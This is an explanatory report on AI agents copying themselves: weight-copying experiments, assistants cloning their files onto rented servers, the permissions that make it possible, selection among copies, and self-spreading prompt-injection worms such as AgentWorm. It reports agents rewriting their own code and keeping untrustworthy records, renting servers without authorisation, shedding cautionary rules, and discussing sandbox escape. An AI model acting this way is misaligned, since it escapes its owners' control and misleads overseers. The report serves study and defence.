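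In the main runs, only the harness and its instructions moved from machine to machine, not the model. The team had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several invented networks at once, so a shared pool of processors supplied inference to every copy. The researchers tested model installation separately, on machines with real GPUs, and it worked in 22 of 32 tries. Only five of the 33 machines in the main network counted as having a GPU. Copies on the others would have had to send their text to one of those five, or to a machine outside the network, for every decision.

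The 88% is also partly due to the researchers' help. The agent kept making mistakes when it installed its software unaided, so they built tools that did most of the routine work. This helps explain why the two studies seem to disagree about whether breaking in or installation is the difficult part. In the Palisade trials, the Claude and GPT agents broke in easily through simple planted weaknesses but struggled with the installation, which they had to work out for themselves. The Toronto agent, a weaker model facing more varied machines, struggled to break in but had help with the installation.

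The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target needed hundreds of calls to the model. The longest lines of descent averaged more than a day per generation, compared with 54 minutes per step in the Palisade chain. The number of copies grew roughly linearly at first, then flattened as the machines that were easy to infect ran out. The finished runs don't provide a useful reproduction number. Dividing 20.4 new copies by 21.4 agents gives 0.95, but any outbreak that starts from one agent and then stops gives a figure below 1, whether the agents lacked skill or ran out of machines.

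Several times in the laboratory, the agent departed from its design by rewriting its own code after a failed attempt. The researchers therefore could not trust the records it kept, so they checked each machine directly before counting a copy.

### Fifteen television boxes

Both teams relied on data-centre GPUs, which limits the number of possible targets. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic studied what could happen without such GPUs. Their October 12 study consists of several experiments, which news reports sometimes conflated.

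In the first, they bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes at about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 they had chosen. They split the model across the boxes, one piece each, so that the boxes worked out every answer together. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the model ran at 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. At that speed, a reply of 100 tokens takes over four minutes, and a job that needs 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take 14 hours.

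The researchers set up the boxes themselves, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The experiment therefore shows that such hardware can hold a fairly capable model, but it didn't test whether an agent could put one there. The boxes also shared one local network. Hijacked boxes in different homes would have to pass their results over the internet, which would probably be slower.

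In a second experiment, on installation, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get inference running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. GPT-5 failed at this stage in the Palisade trials, but the tasks here were different and the model to install was much smaller.

Small models also improved when they could learn from their predecessors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the first generation of copies managed the setup task 45% of the time, while later generations, which had notes from earlier copies, managed it up to 84% of the time. With this kind of improvement, the reproduction number (R) grows as the outbreak goes on. If everything else stayed the same, a population that began at R = 0.8, and so should die out, would reach about R = 1.5 at the 84% success rate, provided it survived long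 enough to write the notes.

The experiment that made the headlines used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers placed an agent on one and told it to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and 量子位 reports that it reached seven in the fifth. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

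GLM-5.2 was spreading a model with 8 billion parameters, by 量子位's account, rather than its own weights. As with Opus 4.6 and Qwen, a strong model copied a weaker one. If the weaker model cannot spread itself, the spread still depends on the strong model, which needs hardware that no television box can supply. Saxton quotes the researchers' summary: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

### The forecast for small models

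Small models matter because one of them could both do the copying and be the model that is copied. Zhou and Freeman tracked how quickly small open-weight models had improved and projected that, at the same rate, models of 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2's capability by the end of 2026. They think small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after.

The projection extends a trend and is sensitive to small errors. Success rates multiply across the stages, so a model that is slightly worse than expected at each one can be much worse at the whole job. The Palisade results give the forecast some support. Qwen3.6-27B is below the 30-billion-parameter threshold and had already copied its own weights across four machines by May, though against simple targets and on data-centre hardware. The jump from Qwen3.5-35B to Qwen3.6-35B also came from a single new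 release. Both results predate the forecast, so they make the trend more believable but don't test the predicted date. A direct test would be for a model below the threshold to complete the eight-device trial, preferably while spreading itself.

Some evidence from a very small model points the other way. After reading the study, Saxton ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening's test of one tiny model doesn't settle anything about models twenty times its size, but it gives a fair picture of what a single cheap device can comfortably run by itself.

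Even a successful replicator would spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double over days. If the doubling time were three days (an illustrative figure), going from one device to two million would take about nine weeks. That is far slower than the Morris worm and would give defenders time to notice. The difficulty Zhou and Freeman stress is that defenders would have no central point at which to switch it off.

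A network of two million devices would provide only modest computing power. Kimwolf, an existing botnet made up largely of television boxes and cheap routers, reached roughly that size at its peak. According to 量子位, the researchers estimate that this many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, with a combined output equal to that of about 40 NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPUs, which fit in five servers. Anyone who wanted computing power would do better to rent it, so such a network would appeal to a criminal or an agent because it is hard to shut down.

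### Were the targets too weak?

Critics attacked Anthropic's study within a day. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Nolan quotes him as saying the experiment was "engineered to succeed". Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also mentions that the tests left out some security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports other critics' objection that the tests don't show self-replication at all, because the controlling model ran elsewhere.

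The critics are right on that last point, at least about the eight-device trial. GLM-5.2 did not replicate by any definition that requires the copy to have the same abilities as the original. The complaint about instructions is also true, but a criminal would give the same instructions, and the study was about whether models can spread, not whether they would choose to.

The missing login is the more serious problem, and Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that it makes their results an upper bound. Without a login, the test skips the second of the five stages, gaining the right to run software. The results for installation on unfamiliar hardware still hold, because they don't depend on how the agent got in. Devices of this class are also poorly secured outside the laboratory, as a botnet of two million boxes suggests. But if ordinary malware already takes over such devices by the million, an agent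 adds little at that stage. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems".

Air and colleagues answer the same objection by saying that their contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that other researchers are measuring how well agents break in. The weaknesses they planted are common types, but they admit that real websites rarely leave the machine's own login details where their agents found them. A real attacker would usually need several more steps. The success rates of 90% and above for taking control of the target should therefore count for almost nothing in predicting what would happen outside the laboratory, while the figures for getting from control to a working copy should count for more.

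The Toronto team chose its flaws from public catalogues of weaknesses that attackers really use, which makes its individual machines the most realistic of the three. The network as a whole was less realistic. Every machine was vulnerable, none ran active defences, and any machine could reach any other. Guan and colleagues call this a "worst-case flat network" and say that even basic division of the network would limit the worm substantially. They also say that these limits do not affect their main finding, that reasoning, copying and stolen computing power can keep a worm going. That is fair for the claim that such a worm can exist, but not for the reproduction number, which depends on how many machines are vulnerable and how long a copy survives. The design made every machine vulnerable and set almost no limit on how long a copy could survive.

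The researchers also limited the attacking side. The Toronto worm was designed not to hide, and Palisade did not train any model for the job. A determined attacker might do both, but none of these three experiments measured how much that would help against a network with working defences and only a few weak machines.

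## Copying an assistant without its model, and the access this takes

The weights caused much of the difficulty in those experiments, but a personal assistant can copy itself without them, as the Toronto worm did in its main runs. The second assistant needs only a copy of the files, a machine to store them on, and access to a model, which can be different from the one the first assistant used.

An agent that spreads this way is called a personality self-replicator. The idea drew attention in early 2026, when OpenClaw suddenly became popular, but Black and colleagues had already included the case in RepliBench in April 2025. They labelled it "API only", after the interface a program uses to send text to a provider's model. RepliBench's tasks on obtaining hardware and money are therefore also relevant to an agent that doesn't need its own copy of the weights.

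People who worry about personality self-replicators mostly expect the kinds of harm that computer viruses do, such as scams, spam and the use of computing power that somebody else pays for, rather than a catastrophe. They expect these agents to arrive earlier than ones that copy their own weights, because copying a few files takes much less skill.

### Fifty kilobytes

The files that distinguish one OpenClaw assistant from another total about 50 kilobytes. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, or 20 million times as much. Over a home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, uploading the files would take 0.04 seconds, while uploading the model's weights would take more than nine days. An assistant with a long history might have a megabyte of text, which would still upload in under a second.

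The part that shapes the assistant's behaviour can't grow much beyond this. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw by default cuts off each of these files at 20,000 characters. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) lists eight of them, so at most about 160,000 characters reach the model this way, however long the assistant has been running. The assistant has to search for anything older.

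The files can also move from one harness to another. Nous Research's *Migrate from OpenClaw* explains how to bring an assistant's persona, memory and instructions into Hermes, a competing harness. The import leaves out passwords and keys unless the user asks for them.

The comparison with a terabyte exaggerates how much data an agent must upload. An agent can download an open-weight model onto the new machine without uploading anything, as Opus 4.6 often did in the Palisade trials, and many useful models are much smaller than a terabyte. The difference in hardware is harder to avoid, because only a copy that buys its inference from a provider can run on the cheapest rented server.

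### From a second assistant to a spreading one

Suppose the woman who wanted $300 back on her television asks her assistant to set up a copy of itself on a rented server. The assistant logs in to her hosting account, creates a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies its agent files across and starts the new assistant. She now has two assistants with the same character and standing instructions.

OpenClaw's documentation treats moving an assistant to a new machine as a routine job that takes a few steps and doesn't require the owner to repeat the original setup. The copy runs without the original, and if the owner's hosting login was copied too, the copy could make another. She is safe because the server appears in her account and on her bill, so she knows where the copy is and can delete it.

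The example stops being harmless when an assistant starts a copy she can't list and stop, such as one in an account it opened for itself. A server she has simply forgotten usually isn't such a case, since it still shows up on her card statement and will probably disappear when the card expires. A host accountable to nobody would be worse. In early 2026 one project advertised a network where agents could run copies of themselves with no gatekeeper, though it showed no working demonstration and may well have been a cryptocurrency scam.

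Copying can also remove the owner's restrictions. OpenClaw keeps the settings that control an assistant's tools outside the folder that holds its agent files. A copy of only that folder includes the assistant's character and memory but none of its limits, and the copying agent chooses the new harness's settings. So limits that the owner sets on her own machine have to work before the first copy starts. After that, only limits enforced by others, such as her bank, the hosting company or the model provider, still apply to the copy.

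### Eight permissions

A personal assistant may have eight kinds of access that matter for copying, and all of them have ordinary uses.

With lasting memory, the woman doesn't have to explain the refund again in every session. The assistant can also continue a plan from one session to the next, and a copy can start with what the original has learned. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which includes an examination of OpenClaw's code, reports that the model can write to both the assistant's memory and the files that define the assistant. If the owner makes all of these read-only, the assistant may still be able to copy them, but every copy will start from the text she approved, and an unfinished plan will be harder to resume.

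To convert a video or test a program, an assistant needs permission to run software. It needs the same permission to install a harness on another machine and start it, which lets a copy run without the original. Without that permission, an assistant could still send its files somewhere, but a person or another program would have to start them. A sandbox is a middle option that lets programs run in a closed-off area without reaching the rest of the computer. However, OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* gives "full access, no sandbox" as a common pattern for a personal agent. The assistant may also schedule jobs, such as a weekly report, that continue after the chat ends.

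Open network access is useful for comparing prices because nobody can list every shop in advance. Copying the assistant also requires network access, to reach a host, fetch the harness and contact a model. Limiting the assistant to a list of approved sites would stop it from reaching an unfamiliar host, but the list will probably include a site for sharing files or code, where 50 kilobytes of text would not look unusual.

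Sending messages is a large part of what people want an assistant for, but it also lets the assistant reach people and other agents, who might do the copying for it. OpenClaw's *Security* warns that agents with the message tool can by default send to other conversations and other messaging services. An owner can close this route by confining messages to the current conversation, but that doesn't stop an assistant that can rent a server from copying itself there.

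Stored credentials let the assistant search a mailbox or change a booking. A hosting login can also give a copy a machine to run on, and a model provider's key gives it inference. A copy with neither cannot generate text until it finds another model it can use. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends credentials that expire quickly, cover one task and stay out of the text given to the model. A copy that takes a one-hour key can run for only an hour unless it gets a new one, and shortening the time a copy can run lowers its reproduction number.

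Opening accounts helps an assistant use booking sites and free trials, but it may matter more for spread than anything else on this list, because an account in the assistant's own name doesn't appear in any of the owner's records. An email address is usually the first thing needed to sign up, and each dot is due to get its own. The assistant still has to get past phone checks and the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and companies that rent out servers usually want a card as well. If the woman does all the signing up herself, her assistant's copies can run only in accounts that she knows about or that belong to someone else.

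An assistant that can spend money on a subscription or a train ticket could also pay to keep a copy running. Some hosts have free plans, so a spending limit may not prevent the first copy, but inference charges add up. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes a wake-up about every 30 minutes, or 48 a day. If the assistant reads 50 kilobytes each time, roughly 12,500 tokens, it uses 600,000 tokens a day before doing any work. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that is about $18 a month. One copy's charges could go unnoticed on somebody's bill, but ten thousand copies would cost $180,000 a month.

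An assistant might also spend money on a copy of itself while trying to do its job. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the invoices aren't held up. The supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit, but nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a contract. If the agent's own server were about to lapse instead, the same reasoning could lead it to rent a replacement and copy itself there.

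The last kind of access is permission to act without approval. People who want work done overnight don't want to be woken for each step, and developers have been moving toward letting agents work unattended. Willison reports that Anthropic made auto mode, which works without step-by-step approval, the default in its coding agent Claude Code for several plans. Requiring approval stops a chain of actions at the first step that needs it, but this helps only if the owner reads what she is approving. It also covers only the assistant that asks her. A copy on a new harness will ask whoever its settings name, if it asks anyone.

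### Why single permissions are the wrong thing to count

An assistant that can run software but has no network access can fill one computer with copies of itself but can't spread to others. One that can browse but can't run software can read about servers but can't set up a copy on them. An assistant with both abilities, a hosting login, and the freedom to work through the night has everything it needs to carry out the woman's request. It wouldn't need the message tool, or even lasting memory if it finished in one session.

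Several organisations and writers have published rules about which abilities an agent should not combine. Most address a different problem, prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a message, page or file as an instruction. The best known comes from Willison (2025), who warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily trick an agent into sending away private data if the agent has access to that data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. He advises users to avoid the combination entirely, because models can't reliably distinguish instructions by their source. He is also scornful of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

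Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this. It allows an agent to have any two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. If the agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. Meta's version is broader than Willison's because it covers changes, such as creating a server, as well as the external communication needed to steal email.

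Both rules allow an agent to copy itself if nobody outside is manipulating it. One of Meta's examples is a programming agent that works across a company's internal systems with few interruptions. It has sensitive access and can make changes, but it meets Meta's rule because it reads only trusted material. An agent with that much access would have most of what it needs to start copies of itself, and a careless instruction from its owner would count as trusted material. Meta says that satisfying the rule is not sufficient protection against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

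Lasting memory is also a problem for the rule. Meta applies its limit to each session separately, but an OpenClaw assistant that reads a stranger's web page on Monday may write a line from it into its memory file. The harness will load that line on Tuesday, when the assistant has the mailbox open, yet neither session appears to break the rule. Designers can address this by treating memory as untrusted whenever the assistant has written to it after reading outside text, though that would make memory much less convenient.

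OpenAI's guide is more relevant to copying. It recommends reviewing each ability alone and in combination. One of its two examples is the ability to run commands combined with unrestricted network access, a combination that can bypass higher-level controls. For instance, if an owner has turned off the email tool, the assistant may still be able to write a program that sends email. OpenAI also asks what an agent can complete before somebody else has to make a decision. This question is useful for the overnight server, but each company still has to decide which actions are serious enough to need approval.

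OpenClaw makes a more concrete recommendation, which is to turn off four tools for any agent that handles untrusted content. These tools manage the harness, schedule jobs, start other sessions and send messages to them. But OpenClaw's sample settings for a public agent, which presumably reads messages from strangers, allow that agent to start other sessions and message them.

| Rule | What it limits | Could an agent that follows it still copy itself? |
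|---|---|---|
| Willison | Private data, untrusted content and outside communication in one agent | Yes, for example if it reads only trusted text |
| Meta | More than two of: untrusted input, sensitive access, making changes or communicating | Yes, for the same reason |
| OpenAI | Risky pairs, such as running commands with open network access, and serious actions without approval | Not without approval, if renting a server counts as serious |
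| OpenClaw | Four tools, for agents that handle untrusted content | Yes, if it may run software and reach a host |

A rule aimed at copying would have to stop an agent that can start software on a new machine from also obtaining that machine, and the inference a copy needs, without somebody's approval. This would inconvenience few people, since hardly anyone needs an assistant to rent servers without asking. Companies whose agents start and stop servers as part of the job would instead need a fixed pool of machines or a cap on the number of running copies.

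### What a copy cannot do without

An assistant copied without its model needs a server, access to a model, and money or somebody's account to pay for both. The hosting company can shut down the server, the model provider can refuse to serve the copy, and a bank can block the payment card. The copies that Zhou and Freeman have in mind run their own weights on hijacked devices, so they don't need any of these companies.

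If all the copies use the woman's provider key, she can cut them off from the model by cancelling it, including any copies she doesn't know about. Deleting the second server would stop only the assistant on that server. OpenAI notes that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. Ending a task may leave another service with a valid token, and revoking a credential doesn't halt work already under way, so she should do both.

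A provider can do the same on a much larger scale if it can recognise the copies. Exact copies are easier to recognise because they send the same personality text with every turn. The first one is harder to recognise because, to the hosting company and the provider, it looks much like the small programs their paying customers use to send requests to a model. Nobody may have a reason to investigate it if it isn't bothering anyone.

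The main objection to this reassuring picture is that a copy can change suppliers. It could take its files to another host, and *Migrate from OpenClaw* shows that they can survive a change of harness. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* reports that OpenClaw has a tool that lets the model switch the current session to a different model. The objection was weaker early in 2026, when only a few companies had models that could keep a long task going, so a handful of refusals would have ended most outbreaks. It is stronger now that an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, has completed whole copying tasks. Anyone with suitable hardware can serve such a model, so no single company's refusal would be decisive.

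Even then a copy needs hardware and has to pay for it. Cryptocurrency payments are harder to block than card payments, although transfers on most networks leave a public record. Agents have tried to earn money by trading, taking small jobs and issuing digital tokens, with many failures and some successes. A person might also pay the bills, out of greed or enthusiasm.

How hard such an agent is to stop therefore depends on how it gets access to a model and who pays for it. A copy on a rented server that uses its owner's key to a well-known model should be easy to stop once somebody notices it. A copy that pays its own bills and switches between several sellers of open-weight inference would be much harder to stop. If it rents a GPU and runs the model itself, it becomes an agent that copies its whole model, with the hardware costs that involves.

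### Would selection make them better at spreading?

Another reason to take personality self-replicators seriously is that they could evolve. Assistants edit their own files, so copies will differ. Some versions will spread more than others and become more common, and their copies will inherit whatever helped. Over time, the surviving agents should become better at spreading and more inclined to do it, even if nobody designed them that way and the agents, like chain letters, don't want anything.

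Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested whether language models can evolve. He built tiny models that reproduce by writing out a "genome", a program that trains the next model to write the same program. Errors the model makes in writing it are the mutations. He did not test assistants or their text files, so applying his results to them takes some inference.

The first results seem to count against the argument. Hintze followed a genome of 1,791 bytes for three generations, with 20 offspring in each. Between 14 and 15 of the 20 were exact copies. All the others failed, because the genome was nearly all program code and almost any change broke it. One of them saved the new model under a garbled file name, where nothing would look for it.

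He then added 1,027 bytes of comments, text in a program that the computer ignores. A mutation in the comments did no harm, and all 20 offspring of the mutant inherited it. Small errors in agent files are much more like mutations in comments than mutations in code. If a line in an assistant's instructions reads "check the malbox every morning", the assistant will still check the mailbox. Most such errors would probably make no difference, so the high death rate in Hintze's first experiment is a poor guide to assistants.

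Selection did improve copying when mutations had something useful to change. Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately bad copier, whose offspring were exact copies only about 5.5% of the time. Its genome included a list of settings that could change without breaking the program, and each organism had the same computing budget. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies, mainly because of two mutations. The population nearly died out early on, with only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms viable in each of generations 1 to 3.

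This supports the claim that selection can make a replicating model better at replicating. However, Hintze's models became more accurate at copying, and an assistant that copies text files already copies them perfectly. It would have to improve at something else, such as finding hosts or avoiding notice, and Hintze's models did nothing comparable.

Perfect copying also hinders evolution, because selection can't act on identical copies. In another experiment, Hintze had models copy their weights directly and change them slightly each time. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates and scored them on a simple game of catching some falling blocks and avoiding others. Average scores rose from 50% to only 57–60%. At the highest mutation rate most populations died out, but 12 survived by turning the instruction that changes the weights into a code comment. Each did so independently,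 and from then on its members copied themselves exactly and stopped evolving.

Freezing helped in that experiment because so many mutations were fatal, and a parent that never mutates loses no offspring to them. Most edits to agent files are probably harmless, so freezing would be less of an advantage there. It could still happen in a lineage of assistants, particularly if some edits damage the instructions for copying. A frozen lineage would be easier for a provider to recognise, but it could keep spreading for as long as its old methods worked, and the model behind it could still solve new problems case by case.

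Owners can also freeze an agent's personality file. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* describes thirteen OpenClaw agents that had no permission to write to their own personality files, a restriction meant to prevent the personality drift that Shambaugh had documented. This removes one source of variation, although an agent that sets up its own copy could give the copy permission to write to its file.

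Hintze's experiments differ most from assistants in that his mutations were random, while an assistant edits its files for reasons. It might note which host accepted its registration, and every later copy would start with that note. Anthropic's small models did better at their setup task with notes from earlier copies, which is direct evidence that inherited text can help. Hintze discusses a similar process, in which a model copies its weights and then trains the copy on a text that the model has inherited and varied. He calls this Lamarckian, after the old theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life, but he did not test it. Editing agent files would achieve the same effect with much less computation.

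One of his findings probably does carry over to assistants: parts of the genome that made no difference to reproduction decayed. In one lineage, the genome carried 100 facts that the model could answer questions about, and nothing rewarded correct answers. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had mutated and the model could answer 84 of the questions. A line in an assistant's files such as "ask before spending money" doesn't help the assistant spread and might well hinder it. Copies that lost the line could leave more descendants than copies that kept it, so a harmless assistant's lineage could become less careful without anyone intending it.

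This process is limited because editing files doesn't alter the model's weights. Selection could lead to better notes, remove inconvenient rules or favour files that name a different model, but it can't give a model abilities it lacks.

Selection also requires enough copies. Suppose a lineage starts with R = 0.8, so it makes four new copies on average before it dies out. Suppose also that one copy in a thousand happens to get a change that raises R to 1.2. (Both figures are invented.) A lineage with R = 1.2 has a 31% chance of surviving, so the chance that any one start leads to lasting growth is about 4 × 0.001 × 0.31, or one in 800. With 1,000 separate starts, the chance that at least one leads to lasting growth is about 71%. Whether there would be 1,000 starts depends on how many assistants try to copy themselves.

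## Spreading through other agents and through people

An instruction can spread among assistants even if none of them copies a program or rents a server. One assistant reads some text, treats it as an instruction, saves it and passes it on to another assistant, which does the same. The number of running agents doesn't change, but more and more of them follow an instruction that none of their owners gave.

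Suppose the shop's reply to the woman who wants her $300 back contains an instruction for any assistant that reads it to repeat the instruction in its own messages. If her assistant reads the email and follows the instruction, the prompt injection has worked. Many prompt injections have a single aim, such as stealing a password, and go no further than the first victim. One that also contains an instruction to repeat it can spread like a chain letter, from each assistant that follows it to the assistants that read its messages.

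A chain of this kind needs three conditions:

- The agent reads text that strangers can write, and sometimes obeys it.
- The agent keeps the text somewhere, so that it can act on it again.
- The agent can put text where other agents will read it.

Mail and web browsing meet the first condition, lasting memory and editable agent files meet the second, and email, group chats and shared documents meet the third. The sentence can spread from one assistant to the next without the second condition, because an assistant can repeat it in the reply it is already writing. But an assistant that stores the sentence may pass it on hundreds of times instead of once. Memory therefore greatly affects the number of attempts, and so the reproduction number R.

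This kind of spread costs little because every new carrier is already running at its owner's expense. But an instruction can only reach agents that someone else has set up.

### From email assistants to AgentWorm

In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated such a chain among simulated email assistants. They called their worm Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988. The assistants looked up stored messages when drafting a reply, so an injection in one email could end up in later replies and reach other mailboxes. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits the study with establishing that language-model systems could spread a worm by themselves.

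Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) object in *AgentWorm* that these assistants were toy versions. They also point out that Morris II never gained lasting control of an assistant and stopped spreading once the assistant no longer retrieved the infected message.

In March 2026 the researchers ran a harder test, using unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. They tested five models, three routes of infection and three harmful tasks, with 50 trials of each combination, for a total of 2,250. A trial counted as a success only if the target assistant stored the instruction in its files, carried out the harmful task after a restart, and passed the instruction on. This happened in 63% of trials. The rate varied widely by model, from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5.

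The route mattered too. The researchers also ran 90 chains, each limited to five hops from one agent to the next.

| Route | Success, five models | Average hops (maximum five) |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on from a market | 82% | 4.8 |
| Web page | 51% | 4.1 |
| Direct message | 55% | 3.0 |

Instructions sent by direct message became vaguer and less commanding as each model rewrote them slightly before passing them on. Web pages and add-ons avoid this problem because every agent points the next one to the same file. But this also gives defenders a single file to delete, and nobody in the trials tried to delete it. The chain lengths may also overstate the worm's ability to spread, since the study's default model, MiniMax-M2.5, was the one that complied most often.

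Zhang and colleagues then project the spread among 40,000 OpenClaw assistants. They assume that each affected assistant meets five others per round, which gives R = 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. Even with Kimi-K2.5, about 95% of assistants end up affected if owners clean up 5% of the affected ones each round. If owners clean up half each round, the share settles between 37% and 58%, depending on the model.

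The calculation uses measured success rates, but the figure of five contacts is a guess. The woman's assistant mostly writes to her, to shops and to her friends, and few of them may have an assistant that reads the message. At a 63% success rate, R exceeds 1 if each affected assistant reaches an average of 1.6 susceptible ones before somebody cleans it up. An assistant in a busy group chat for agents could reach that many within minutes, while one that needs approval for every email might never reach them. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread outside the laboratory, where agents have other messages to handle and people may notice something odd.

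These attacks also work on harnesses other than OpenClaw. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes a worm that crosses between harnesses without any human action. Zhang and colleagues also moved their worm to Hermes, the competing harness that can import OpenClaw assistants. Hermes scans add-ons before installing them, and it blocked the original version every time. An adapted version got past the scanner and succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the same route and model on OpenClaw. The scanner and other differences in design made the attack harder.

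*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated system for finding weaknesses in its models, discovered self-copying prompt injections in June 2026. The injections led an agent to carry out a harmful task and to copy the injection into its own emails, files or code comments. This all happened in simulation, and OpenAI's published examples show one agent copying the injection, not a chain of agents passing it on.

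OpenAI now trains its models to resist self-copying attacks, among others. It says GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained with GPT-Red's help, had a sixth as many failures on its hardest test of direct prompt injection. A sixfold drop in AgentWorm's success rate would reduce an R of 4.2 to 0.7, and outbreaks would die out. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's test measured a different kind of attack. But it suggests that a model can stop an outbreak even with a failure rate that would be unacceptable to someone protecting a single mailbox.

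### Warnings and sandboxes

Zhang and colleagues tested several defences on four of the five models. Without any defence, attacks on these four succeeded 65% of the time overall. The simplest defence was to add a warning to the agent files. General advice to be careful lowered the rate to 55%, and telling the agent to treat outside text as information, not instructions, lowered it to 53%. With only 60 trials for each warning, the difference between those two results is not meaningful. A specific rule against changing its own files at a stranger's request lowered the rate to 37%, but that would still allow spread among well-connected agents.

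In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that a brief warning made agents almost immune to ideas that agents adopt and then promote to others. Some of the ideas they studied were harmless, such as a devotion to whales, and others were harmful, such as the belief that AI should dominate people. In one experiment, six agents shared a programming project, and the researchers gave one of them an idea and the drive to spread it. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end of the experiment.

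Support for whale conservation spread well between agents, and a group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents started their own conservation project. Harmful ideas spread less easily. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 completely resisted the idea of AI supremacy, while Gemini 3 Flash and two open-weight models did not.

One likely reason warnings worked so much better here is that these agents had to be persuaded to join a cause, and an agent that expects persuasion can recognise it. The AgentWorm assistants only had to carry out a request. Once they had stored it, the warning and the malicious instruction were in the same file, and the model gave them equal authority. The two studies also used different models, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

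The whale experiment is weaker evidence that ideas pass from agent to agent than it looks, because the first agent could message all the others directly. When the researchers let the first agent message only one other, which then had to convince the rest, far fewer agents adopted the idea. In a separate experiment, ideas passed along a chain of agents that met briefly and lost everything except their files between sessions. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited", which seems right for ideas of this kind.

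Controls outside the model were more reliable in the AgentWorm study. Limiting the commands an assistant could run prevented every harmful task, but 70% of the assistants still passed the instruction on, compared with 76% without the limit. An owner would see nothing wrong with such an assistant while it infected others. Running all its tools in a sandbox stopped the spread in every trial, because any change to the agent files disappeared when the session ended. (This would also stop the assistant from making useful changes to those files, which is a real cost to an owner who wants it to learn.)

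Few owners seem to use either control. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw settings files on GitHub. Three of them limited commands, and none turned on the sandbox. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but OpenClaw's documentation calls running without a sandbox a common choice for a personal agent.

### Add-ons and packages

An add-on is the easiest way to get an assistant to follow an instruction it might otherwise refuse. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, contain instructions and sometimes programs, and anyone can publish one on the ClawHub market. According to Zhang and colleagues, ClawHub scans for malicious software but doesn't require anyone to review a skill before publication. Installing a skill normally involves following its setup instructions. Even with Kimi-K2.5, which resisted the other two routes about two-thirds of the time, the add-on succeeded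 in 53% of trials.

Malicious skills were already a familiar subject on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, by February 2026. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) sorted the forum's most-discussed posts into 98 topics, and the third largest was the safety of shared code, including malicious skills on ClawHub. This indicates concern about malicious add-ons but doesn't show how many machines they reached.

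A software package can also deliver a whole agent. If an attacker tampered with a popular coding tool, its next update could install OpenClaw on thousands of developers' machines. This would be a serious security failure, but the agent would not be spreading itself, because every copy would come from one publisher and removing the bad update would stop new ones. If none of the installed agents infected anything else, R would be zero, however many there were. The agents would be spreading themselves if they used their owners' accounts to tamper with more packages in the same way.

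### Outside the laboratory

No one has documented a self-copying instruction passing along a chain of agents outside a laboratory, but several public cases meet one or two of the three conditions.

Cross describes three flaws in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for business agents, which Zenity Labs disclosed in September 2026. A stranger could steal customer data by filling in a sales form with text that hijacked the agent reading it. Salesforce has fixed the flaws. The flaws show that prompt injection works against a widely sold product, but Cross does not report the agent infecting another one.

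Agents have also left text for other agents on a public German wiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports about 18,000 messages there from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, but it mentions no instruction to copy the messages elsewhere.

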